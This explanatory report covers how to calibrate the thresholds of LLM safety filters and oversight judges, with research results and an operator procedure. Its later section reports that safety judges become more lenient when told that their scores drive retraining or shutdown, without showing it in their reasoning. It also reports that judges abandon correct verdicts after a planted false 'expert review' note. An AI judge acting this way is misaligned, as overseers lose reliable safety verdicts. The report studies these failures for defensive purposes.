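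Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with random thresholds between 0 and 1, using the scoring rule from Kalai and colleagues. The refusal rate barely depended on the threshold, and the model refused too often even at a threshold of 0. They then trained the model to state a confidence p instead, with a reward of 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected reward is 2pq − p², which is highest when the stated confidence is accurate (p = q). Code then compares p with the threshold, so the threshold is again external to the model.

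*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* traces the failure to the training algorithm. The algorithm samples several answers to each problem, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model answers a problem eight times and is right six times. The reward for a right answer is 1 at any threshold, while the reward for a wrong answer is −1 at a threshold of 50% and −9 at 90%. After the subtraction and division, a right answer gets 0.58 and a wrong one gets −1.73 at both thresholds, so the size of the penalty has no effect. It can matter only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

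The researchers left out the division. Without it, the largest penalties could dominate training, so they also multiplied all rewards for a threshold t by (1 − t)^b and gradually raised b from 0 to 1. This shrinks the rewards at high thresholds without changing when answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining. When they put the division back, the model's abstention rates at different thresholds became nearly the same again, which is good evidence for their explanation. The explanation may not apply to the results of Mohamadi and colleagues, who used a version of the algorithm without the division for at least their puzzle models.

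With the new method, a 4-billion-parameter model learned to follow the accuracy requested in the prompt. As the request rose from 10% to 90%, the model's average abstention rate over eight tests rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%. On competition mathematics, the researchers varied the request in steps of one percentage point. Abstention rose steadily apart from small reversals, which they attribute to sampling noise, and it kept rising up to a request of 95%, although training had covered requests only up to 90%. A comparison model trained to state its confidence did so only in steps of 0.1, so applying an external threshold to its stated confidence offered far fewer operating points.

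The flat responses in earlier experiments therefore don't reflect a fixed limit of small models. But the skill transferred poorly to some kinds of question. SimpleQA is a test of short factual questions, most of which the trained model couldn't answer. Its accuracy there averaged 38 percentage points below the requested level, compared with 39 for a model without the threshold training. The trained model avoided some errors by declining more questions, but an operator who asked for 90% accuracy would still have got far less.

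Applying an external threshold to the model's trained confidence worked about as well overall as the instruction. It earned more points per question than the instruction for the 4-billion-parameter model (0.235 against 0.214) and fewer for a 30-billion-parameter model (0.236 against 0.261). The researchers did not recalibrate the stated confidence for each test, which might have improved the external threshold's results. The results are averages over many questions, so a model could still decline a question at a 50% threshold and answer it at a 90% threshold.

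A developer could train a safety filter the same way, by penalizing false alarms and misses by different amounts. This would require a large set of labelled messages, whereas mathematics problems come with answers that a program can check.

### Learning to act on stated costs

Yamin and colleagues trained the six small models whose decisions had often contradicted their probabilities. For each case, they averaged five probabilities the model had produced before any costs were given. They then trained the model to repeat that average when the prompt included costs, and to choose the action with the lowest expected cost. The training didn't use the actual outcomes, so it could teach a model to act on its estimates but not to improve them.

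The researchers trained the models on 15 subject areas, such as student dropout and loan default, and tested them on five more. They also left some ways of describing the costs out of the training. For example, they trained one version of each model without bets or trades, then tested it on both.

The improvement carried over well to new subjects. When the models answered directly, the rate of decisions that contradicted the model's own probability was at most three percentage points higher on new subjects than on familiar ones. The improvement carried over less well to new descriptions of the costs. When training had left out a whole class of descriptions, between 16% and 43% of direct decisions were still contradictory. Training the models to write out the calculation worked better overall, with error rates below 2% for three of the larger models on familiar descriptions. On unfamiliar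 classes, however, three of the six models did worse than they had when prompted to reason step by step before training.

The researchers also trained models to notice when the prompt left out a cost. The correct response was to give a probability, name the missing cost and make no decision. After training on direct answers, the smallest Gemma model correctly identified which cost was missing, or that none was, in 85% of cases, and the others did so in at least 93%. But these models still misapplied the costs in 12% to 27% of the cases where the prompt gave all of them. Using two trained models worked better. One checked for missing costs and passed the complete cases to the other, which had been trained only to decide. The pair gave the right response in 88% to 99% of cases for five of the six models.

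All of these tests used the same five cost ratios as the training, so they don't show whether a model trained on ratios of 5:1 and 10:1 would handle 7:1. If the costs are available as numbers, code can compare the model's probability with the cut-off without making such mistakes. The training is more useful when the costs are described only in prose.

### Measuring the criterion on a common scale

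Dong and colleagues changed the criterion without changing the prompt. To compare criteria between models, they first needed questions for which the strength of the evidence was known. Their test, FLIPACT, describes a situation and a tool and asks whether using the tool is wise. Each situation has a whole number v for how far it is from normal, and each tool changes that number by m. The evidence for using the tool is the improvement it brings:

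ΔU = |v| − |v + m|

A very dry room has v = −2 and a humidifier has m = +2, so ΔU is 2 and the right answer is "yes". In a dangerously wet room, with v = +3, the same humidifier gives ΔU = −2 and the answer is "no". Language models helped classify the tools, but this rule determined the answers to all 1,880 questions.

For each of 44 open models, the researchers then fitted a curve to the share of "yes" answers:

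P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp[−a(ΔU − τ)])

The slope a measures discrimination, and the criterion τ is the amount of evidence at which the fitted curve crosses 50%. An unbiased model would have a τ of about 0.

The accuracy figures imply that the earlier release of Mistral-Small-24B (τ = +2.18) answered "yes" to 44% of the questions where "yes" was right and 22% of those where it was wrong. The later release (τ = −1.10) answered "yes" to 76% and 48%. By the usual formulas, d′ changed only from about 0.6 to 0.8, while c moved from about +0.5 to −0.3. An operator who upgraded without adjusting anything would have seen the false-alarm rate more than double.

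The models responded mostly to whether a tool would help, not to how much. The median model said "yes" to 43% of the questions at ΔU = 1 and 46% at ΔU = 3. In nine of the 21 models with a well-measured criterion, the share of "yes" answers never reached 50%, so only the fitted curve crosses 50%. A τ of +2.18 therefore doesn't mean that the model starts saying "yes" at 2.18 units of evidence. τ also didn't consistently predict c on other benchmarks, so it isn't a general measure of a model's caution.

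### Changing the criterion inside the model

Dong and colleagues used activation steering to move the criterion. They found the direction in a model's internal activity that best separated its own "yes" answers from its "no" answers. While the model generated an answer, they added λ times that direction to its activity about 60% of the way through its layers. They controlled the criterion by changing λ, without giving the model any instruction about caution.

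They tested steering on When2Call, the benchmark of whether a model calls an outside tool when it should. On the earlier Mistral release, steering raised the share of cases with a tool call from 37% to 55%, moved c from +0.39 to −0.13 and reduced accuracy by three points. All five models in the main test moved toward acting, but the evidence that steering caused the shift was not always convincing. For Qwen3.5-27B, steering in a random direction at the same strength had as large an effect. For Phi-4, the effect didn't hold up when the researchers chose λ on half of the examples and measured it on the other half.

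The change can also be made permanent. In distillation, one model learns to reproduce the output of another. Here each model learned to reproduce the answers of its own steered copy on half of the FLIPACT questions, and then answered the other half without steering:

| Model | τ before | τ after | a before | a after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +2.33 | −2.11 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 60% | 64% |
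| Qwen3.5-9B | +1.88 | +0.86 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 65% | 70% |
| Gemma 3 12B | +2.17 | +0.30 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 59% | 61% |
| Mistral-Small-24B (earlier release) | +3.47 | +0.19 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 59% | 62% |

Steering moved the criterion toward acting in all four models, though the shift for Gemma was just short of statistical significance. Steering in a random direction moved it at most a fifth as far. Discrimination did not change significantly in any model, but a substantial change remains possible for Qwen3-8B and Mistral. Qwen3-8B went from a strong bias against acting to a about equally strong bias toward it. The researchers chose the steering strength that moved τ furthest without much loss of discrimination, so the experiment shows that steering can move the criterion but does not show that it can set the criterion to a chosen value.

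The shift carried over to six other benchmarks, in which the model decides, for example, whether to call a tool, whether a problem contains enough information, or whether one step of a recipe must come before another. In all 23 combinations of model and benchmark that the researchers scored, c moved toward acting. AUROC changed by no more than about 0.01 on the five benchmarks where they could measure it.

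Much of what carried over may be a preference for the word "yes". When the researchers reversed the FLIPACT questions so that "no" meant acting, most of the shift changed sign. To test this explanation, they trained other copies to imitate a model that merely favored "yes". These copies shifted at least as far as the steered ones on the four benchmarks with yes-or-no answers. They shifted less on the two without such answers, though the Qwen3-8B copies still shifted half to three quarters as far as the steered ones. Some of the shift is therefore a more general readiness to act.

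Making a model readier to act helps only if it was too reluctant before. Balanced accuracy rose by up to six points where the distilled models were initially too reluctant, and mostly stayed the same or fell by up to four points elsewhere. Mistral lost about ten points on one benchmark where it already made nearly every call it should. In a separate test on five benchmarks, steering toward acting reduced balanced accuracy in 12 of 25 combinations. When the researchers used 50 labelled examples from each benchmark to choose the direction and strength of steering, only one combination got worse.

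They got equally good results by adding a constant, chosen in the same way, to the score of an answer word. This constant acts as an external threshold, so steering has no clear advantage for a filter that answers "yes" or "no". Steering could be more useful for an agent that replies freely and has no single answer word to adjust, but the operator needs access to the model's internal activity.

### Letting labels choose the words

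An operator without that access can still search for a better prompt. Susnjak (2026), in *A Reproducible Optimisation Protocol for Calibrating Prompt-Based Large Language Model Workflows*, automated this search for screening papers in a literature review. A small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, selected papers based on their titles and abstracts. A larger model, GPT-5-mini, used the smaller model's errors to rewrite its instructions, while the review's inclusion criteria stayed fixed.

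The search favored the prompt with the highest score on labelled papers. A correct decision earned 1 point, including an irrelevant paper earned 0.4, and excluding a relevant one earned 0. A false alarm therefore lost 0.6 points and a miss lost 1, which made a miss about 1.7 times as bad. With these scores, the ideal cut-off is to include a paper when its probability of being relevant is above 0.6/1.6, or 37.5%. The rewritten prompt contained instructions a person might write, such as to include a paper when its peer-review status was unclear.

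Susnjak used 59 labelled papers to find mistakes, 59 to compare prompts and 1,076 to test the result. The table gives averages over five runs for searches of different lengths, with FPRs calculated from the reported averages.

| Search budget (full evaluations) | Recall | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 89.6% | 39% | 79.1% |
| 2 | 93.8% | 49% | 76.2% |
| 6 | 90.7% | 41% | 79.2% |
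| 12 | 90.5% | 38% | 79.9% |
| 24 | 85.5% | 34% | 81.1% |

The prompt from the shortest search found more of the relevant papers but also produced more false alarms. The longest search lowered recall below that of the starting prompt, even though the score penalized misses more than false alarms. Susnjak suggests that long searches may overfit a small validation set. Only about 37 of the set's 59 papers were relevant, so changing the decision on one of them moved recall by nearly three percentage points.

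The operating point also varied much more between runs after optimization. Across the five runs, the share of papers that the model included had a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points with the starting prompt and between 6 and 10.5 points after optimization. Two teams that followed the same protocol with different samples of labelled papers could therefore get noticeably different filters.

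In this method, the prompt's wording sets the operating point, but a search selects that wording using labelled examples and a numerical penalty for errors. This is calibration, like fitting an external threshold on labelled data, but changing the penalties may require a new search. Susnjak recalculated the results with false-alarm penalties of 0.2 and 0.6 points instead of 0.4 but did not repeat the search, so it is unknown whether a different penalty would have produced a prompt with the intended balance.

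## Consequences for safety filters and oversight judges

Nearly all the messages that a deployed safety filter reads are harmless, so a small change in its FPR can produce thousands of false alarms. Suppose a service receives a million requests, 1,000 of them unsafe, and its filter has a recall of 80%:

| FPR | Unsafe requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 800 | 999 | 44.5% |
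| 1% | 800 | 9,990 | 7.4% |
| 3% | 800 | 29,970 | 2.6% |

Raising the FPR from 1% to 3% would add only ten false alarms in a test with 500 harmless messages, but it adds 19,980 in this service.

The three rows describe filters of different quality, since recall stays the same. If a single filter's cut-off shifts instead, raising the FPR from 1% to 3% lowers the criterion c by 0.45 and raises recall to 90%. The filter then catches about 100 more unsafe requests, with roughly 200 extra false alarms for each. Even a shift of 0.25, the gap that Gupta and Tanwisuth found between their "Answer" and "Refuse" prompts, would raise the FPR from 1% to 1.9% and add about 8,900 false alarms.

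Better discrimination can reduce false alarms without losing recall. In November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that it would flag 48% fewer images than the company's existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. Each flag would therefore be about twice as likely to be correct.

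### Filters that return scores

OpenAI also runs a free moderation service for developers, built on a classifier with fixed categories. According to OpenAI's guide, *Moderation*, the service returns an overall flag, plus a flag and a score from 0 to 1 for each of 13 categories, such as harassment and self-harm. Developers can use the flags or apply cut-offs to the scores. OpenAI advises them to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions to block. It also warns that it will keep upgrading the underlying model, so rules based on the scores may need recalibration.

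The guide doesn't recommend any cut-offs or disclose the ones the service uses to set its flags. In its example, the service flags a frame from a war film for violence, with a score of 0.86, but not for graphic violence, with a score of 0.38. An operator can infer only that the first cut-off is no higher than 0.86 and the second is above 0.38. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the area under the precision-recall curve for each category, from 0.64 for threatening harassment to 0.95 for sexual content. Because that area summarizes performance across all possible cut-offs, an operator can't use it to find the recall or FPR at any one of them.

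Developers have noticed the gap. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one developer asks whether a score of 50% for sexual content means pornography or a short skirt. The thread also includes a request that OpenAI return its own cut-off with every result. OpenAI defines the score as the model's confidence that an image belongs to the category, so it doesn't directly answer the developer's question about severity.

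OpenAI disclosed more about the new image classifier. In *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) welcome its detailed precision and recall figures, which help organizations decide where to set thresholds and when to involve human reviewers. In these figures, the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups, a gap that an overall recall figure would have hidden. One would also need the FPR for each group to tell whether the classifier ranks images tagged as Black less well or only gives them lower scores.

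OpenAI classifies requests to its own models from GPT-5 onward by risk level. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, an organization that repeatedly reaches high levels receives an error and a warning, and loses access to GPT-5 if the requests continue, usually for more than seven days. Waiting for repeated hits protects a customer from being penalized for a single false alarm. It protects large customers less if the count isn't adjusted for how many requests they send, because even a low false positive rate produces many false alarms in a million harmless requests.

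### Filters that read a policy

Newer filters read the operator's written policy along with each message. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open models of this kind, with about 20 and 120 billion parameters. Both reason in writing before giving a verdict. A gaming forum can supply its rules on posts about cheating and later change them without retraining the model. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) adds ready-made policies for protecting teenagers.

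OpenAI promotes the larger model, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, with the phrase "Reasoned decisions, not just scores". An operator can read the reasoning and choose low, medium or high reasoning effort, but OpenAI describes no setting for how certain the model must be before it reports a violation. The weights are open, so an operator can still read the token probabilities of the verdict. These probabilities may work poorly with a strict cut-off, since reasoning lowered recall at a 1% false positive rate in most earlier tests.

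OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes a test in which models applied several policies to each input and got credit only if they were right on all of them. The larger model succeeded on 46.3% of inputs, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 with reasoning and 32.5% for the open model it was built from. Accuracy on each policy can be much higher than these scores. With five policies, for example, a model that was right on each one 86% of the time, independently, would score 47%. Each result describes a single operating point, so the test doesn't show whether a stricter policy would shift the error rates predictably. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can do better than these models.

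Later systems mostly extend the policy side. *SingGuard* (2026) lets the operator activate all or some of its built-in rules, narrow or widen them, and add new ones. *AdaGuard* (2026) takes a list of rules and a recorded interaction, and returns an analysis with the identifiers of the violated rules. Its 4-billion-parameter version was 89.3% accurate on one benchmark and 71.8% accurate on DynaBench. The DynaBench figure only partly measures safety, because many of the benchmark's rules resemble "Never use emojis," as *SafePyramid* (2026) points out. *LPG* (2026) tries to avoid long written reasoning, which made other policy-reading filters more than ten times slower in its measurements.

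An operator can use both a policy and a score. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) lists Google's ShieldGemma as a filter that operators can adapt by changing the prompt and by tuning a threshold.

OpenAI combines the two approaches in another way. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers with high recall first select the relevant content, then a slower model reads the policy and reviews what they selected. Suppose the first stage has a recall of 95% and an FPR of 5%. Of the million requests, 50,900 reach the second stage, and 950 of those are unsafe. To reach an overall recall of 80% and an FPR of 1%, the second stage needs to flag 84% of the unsafe requests it receives and can flag up to 20% of the harmless ones. That is much easier than meeting a 1% FPR, although the remaining harmless requests are harder to recognize. An operator has to calibrate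 the second stage on requests that the first stage has selected, not on ordinary traffic.

### Definition and evidence

A written policy often both defines what counts as a violation and sets how much evidence the filter needs before it flags one. "Allow lock-picking advice for people locked out of their own homes" is part of the definition, while "When in doubt, flag" sets the evidence threshold. The two kinds of instruction can be told apart because, if the filter had every relevant fact about a message, including who wrote it and why, only the definition would still affect the verdict.

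The definition of a violation has to be written in words, because no cut-off can express an exception for locked-out homeowners, but the amount of evidence required can be set as a number. The strict and lenient policies that Weng and colleagues compared differed in both, which is one reason why their results can't show how well a judge adjusts its evidence threshold alone. When OpenAI deploys a new model, it often starts with stricter policies and adjusts them as it learns about the risks, but "stricter" could refer to the definition or the evidence threshold.

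*FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a filter can perform unevenly across safety standards even when its cut-off is refitted for each one. Its benchmark, FlexBench, assigns each text one of five severity levels, from benign to extreme. The strict standard treats only benign texts as safe, the moderate standard also allows low severity, and the loose standard allows everything below high. For each standard, the researchers fitted a new cut-off to the token probabilities of existing filters. On user prompts, one of these filters, Qwen3Guard, still had an F1 score 19.2% lower under the loose standard than under the strict one. GPT-5, which received each standard in its prompt instead, scored over 8% lower under its worst standard than under its best.

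Some of that loss arises because F1 depends on the share of texts that are unsafe, which is half under the strict standard but only a quarter under the loose one. A classifier with a recall of 84% and an FPR of 16% under both standards would see its F1 fall from 0.84 to 0.72. But raising the cut-off also creates a real problem. A filter can assign a high probability that a mild insult is an insult and a lower probability that a question about chemicals is a request for a weapon. A higher cut-off could then still flag the insult but miss the more dangerous message.

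Ding and colleagues' own filter, FlexGuard, gives a severity score from 0 to 100, with suggested cut-offs of 20, 40 and 60 for the three standards. A cut-off can select which definition applies, but only because the researchers first described every severity level in words. The score also doesn't show how strong the evidence is, since a 50 could mean that a text is moderately harmful or that the model can't decide whether it is harmless or extreme.

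### Judges told what their verdicts will lead to

A judge's cut-off can also move when nobody has asked for a change. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026, *Context Over Content*) collected 18,240 verdicts from three open models that judged whether another model's answers were safe. Each judge saw the same 1,520 answers under four system prompts. The plain prompt described the judge only as a helpful assistant. Each of the other three added one consequence of the scores: low-scoring models would be retrained, low-scoring models would be permanently shut down, or high-scoring models would be released to millions of users.

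The framing had the clearest effect on answers that the researchers had designed to be subtly harmful. The table shows the share of these answers that each judge labeled unsafe under the plain prompt, and the change in percentage points under the other prompts. HarmBench and WildGuard are collections of unsafe requests.

| Judge | Test set | Plain prompt | Retraining | Shutdown | Wide release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
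| Qwen2.5-72B | HarmBench | 38.7% | −6.0 | −5.3 | −4.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | HarmBench | 33.1% | −7.1 | −2.3 | −9.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | HarmBench | 38.7% | −6.0 | −5.3 | −7.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | WildGuard | 41.3% | 0.0 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | WildGuard | 34.9% | −1.5 | −6.5 | +2.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | WildGuard | 43.3% | −2.7 | −3.3 | −4.0 |

On HarmBench, all three judges became more lenient under every framing. The largest change came when the prompt mentioned wide release, although the researchers had expected that prompt to make judges stricter. On WildGuard, only DeepSeek-V3 became consistently more lenient.

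Across all four kinds of answer, including good answers, refusals and openly harmful ones, the share judged unsafe fell in 30 of 36 comparisons on HarmBench but in only 16 of 36 on WildGuard. Gupta and colleagues report average changes of −2.2 to −3.5 points over the two sets, but their detailed results give averages of only −0.3 to −2.6. The evidence for greater leniency is therefore good on HarmBench but weak on WildGuard. The experiment also included no equally long but irrelevant notice, so some of the effect may have come from the extra text rather than the consequences it described.

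Where the notices had a clear effect, it sometimes looked just like a change of cut-off. If subtly harmful answers are counted as unsafe and good ones as harmless, the retraining notice raised Qwen's criterion on HarmBench by about 0.17 and left d′ at 1.0. On ordinary questions from a third set, the effect did not look like a simple change of cut-off, because the notices made Qwen and DeepSeek-V3 flag fewer flawed answers but more refusals.

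DeepSeek-R1 was the only judge with visible reasoning. Gupta and colleagues searched that reasoning for words related to the framing, such as "retrain", "shut down" and "millions of users", and found none in what they count as 4,560 verdicts. They conclude that reading a judge's reasoning would not reveal the bias. But their list also included "consequence", "production" and "permanently", which a judge could easily use when discussing a harmful answer. A count of zero is surprising, and the search may not have worked as intended. Even if it did, a keyword search could miss references to the framing in other words.

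These judges are not current frontier models, but *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect of context on newer ones. Its judges, which included Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, checked whether an AI agent had completed a task, and could run code and inspect files. The researchers added a false note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that had been correct without it, depending on the judge and the dataset.

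In 75% of Opus's harmful reversals and 67% of Sonnet's, the judge investigated, reached the correct conclusion and then deferred to the note. On four of the five datasets, notes that claimed failure did more damage than notes that claimed success. The note's claim mattered most, since a note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as irrelevant text of the same length. An operator who sends flagged messages to a second judge should therefore not tell it what the first one decided.

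### Pass rates that depend on the judge

A shift in the judge's criterion changes the score of the model under test. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are unsafe, and the judge has a recall of 80% and an FPR of 5%. The judge flags 12.5% of the answers and passes the other 87.5%. If a sentence about consequences in the judge's prompt raises its criterion by 0.2, recall falls to 74%, the FPR falls to 3.3%, and the pass rate rises to 89.7%. Someone who assumed the judge had not changed would conclude that the share of unsafe answers had fallen from 10% to 7.1%.

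Judges also differ in how strict they are by default. *OSReward* (2026) compared judges of computer-use agents and found that most were lenient, accepting nearly all successful tasks but also many failed ones. A smaller group, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku, was stricter. Every judge's most common error was accepting an incomplete task, and this made up about two-thirds of all errors. A developer can therefore raise an agent's pass rate just by switching to a more lenient judge.

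A fixed set of answers with known labels makes such changes visible. If the judge scores these answers in every test run, in the same context as the new ones, the developer can measure its current recall and FPR and correct the result:

share of unsafe answers = (share flagged − FPR) / (recall − FPR)

In the example, this gives 10% both before and after the shift. The correction assumes that the known answers are about as hard to judge as the new ones.

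### Monitoring while the text appears

Some filters decide repeatedly, after each step of an answer or each turn of a conversation. A cut-off that works for single messages would give these filters too many false alarms. With an FPR of 1% per turn and independent errors, 18% of harmless 20-turn conversations would set off at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99^20). The operator should instead set the cut-off using the most suspicious score from each conversation.

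Schirmer and colleagues compared this simple cut-off with the e-valuator, a more elaborate method that estimates how scores are distributed at each step and accumulates evidence across steps. They fitted the cut-off both by conformal risk control and by a stricter rule that keeps the false alarm rate below the target for nearly every calibration sample, not just on average. They also tested two versions of the e-valuator, and all four monitors used the same scores and calibration data.

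One set of tests looked for mistakes in step-by-step mathematics by Claude Haiku 4.5 and a much weaker model, Mistral-7B. False alarm rates stayed within their limits, except that one e-valuator exceeded the 5% and 10% limits on Mistral's answers. That e-valuator also caught the most errors at strict limits, but its extra false alarms make this less impressive. The other e-valuator caught about as many errors as the stricter version of the simple cut-off. Both versions of the cut-off raised the alarm about halfway through the solution, while the e-valuators raised it much later.

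In one dataset of harmful conversations, an e-valuator caught the most cases. In the other, where a classifier trained for the task supplied the scores, the simple cut-offs caught the most. The simple cut-offs were again faster. For a filter that must stop a harmful answer before the user reads it, speed may matter more than a few points of recall. A single cut-off doesn't account for possible drift in scores as a conversation gets longer, and Schirmer and colleagues suggest separate cut-offs for each step as future work.

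### A procedure for setting the operating point

An operator who needs a particular error rate can proceed as follows.

1. Write the definition. It should cover the exceptions and the severity that counts, and leave out sentences such as "when in doubt, flag". If two people who apply it to the same 100 messages often disagree, it needs more work before anyone sets a cut-off.

2. Freeze everything that can affect the score. This includes the policy, the prompt template, the answer format, the reasoning effort, the model version and any earlier conversation that the filter sees. The prompt should not mention what will happen after the verdict.

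3. Read the finest score available. This is usually the log-odds of the label words. With a text-only interface, the operator can ask for a probability, but should check what share of harmless messages gets the top score, since that share limits how low the FPR can go.

4. Set the cut-off on local data. When unsafe messages are rare, this takes little labelling. In a random sample of 5,000 messages from the example service, only about five would be unsafe. For an FPR of 1%, reviewers can read from the highest score downward until they have found 50 harmless messages, and place the cut-off just above the next one. They need to read fewer than 60 messages, because the few unsafe ones further down hardly affect the calculation. An operator who needs a guarantee can use a slightly stricter count.

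5. Report recall at the chosen FPR. *If you’re presenting a classifier that detects misalignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a better classifier can look worse because someone set its threshold on unrepresentative data. Comparing classifiers at the same FPR avoids this. The unsafe examples will mostly have to come from past incidents or deliberate attacks, since a random sample would need about 100,000 messages to contain 100 of them. Even with 100, a measured recall of 80% is compatible with a true recall between about 71% and 87%.

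6. Recheck after any change of prompt or model. The operator should keep the labelled messages, score them again and reset the cut-off. An alias such as "omni-moderation-latest" can point to a new model without any action by the operator, so a scheduled check is safer than waiting for an announcement. New kinds of traffic require new labels.

### When an instruction is enough

Many filters don't need this procedure. A hobby forum with 300 posts a day gets about three false alarms a day at an FPR of 1% and nine at 3%. If a moderator looks at every flagged post before removing it, the higher rate adds only a few minutes of work a day. An instruction to flag only clear violations is adequate there, and the moderator can reword it if it produces too many flags.

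An instruction is also reasonable when the operator has no labeled examples yet, or only needs the filter to flag more or fewer messages, as with the support chatbot that refused too many harmless questions. The operator should compare the number of flags before and after the change, because cautious wording occasionally has the opposite effect. An instruction alone is a poor choice when the filter automatically blocks messages at a large scale, or when someone will cite the judge's pass rate as evidence that a model is safe.

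An operator who starts with an instruction can still measure the results. If reviewers check every flag and unsafe messages are rare, the number of false alarms divided by the total number of messages is very close to the false positive rate. The operator can't calculate recall from these reviews, because the reviewers never see the unsafe messages that the filter let through.
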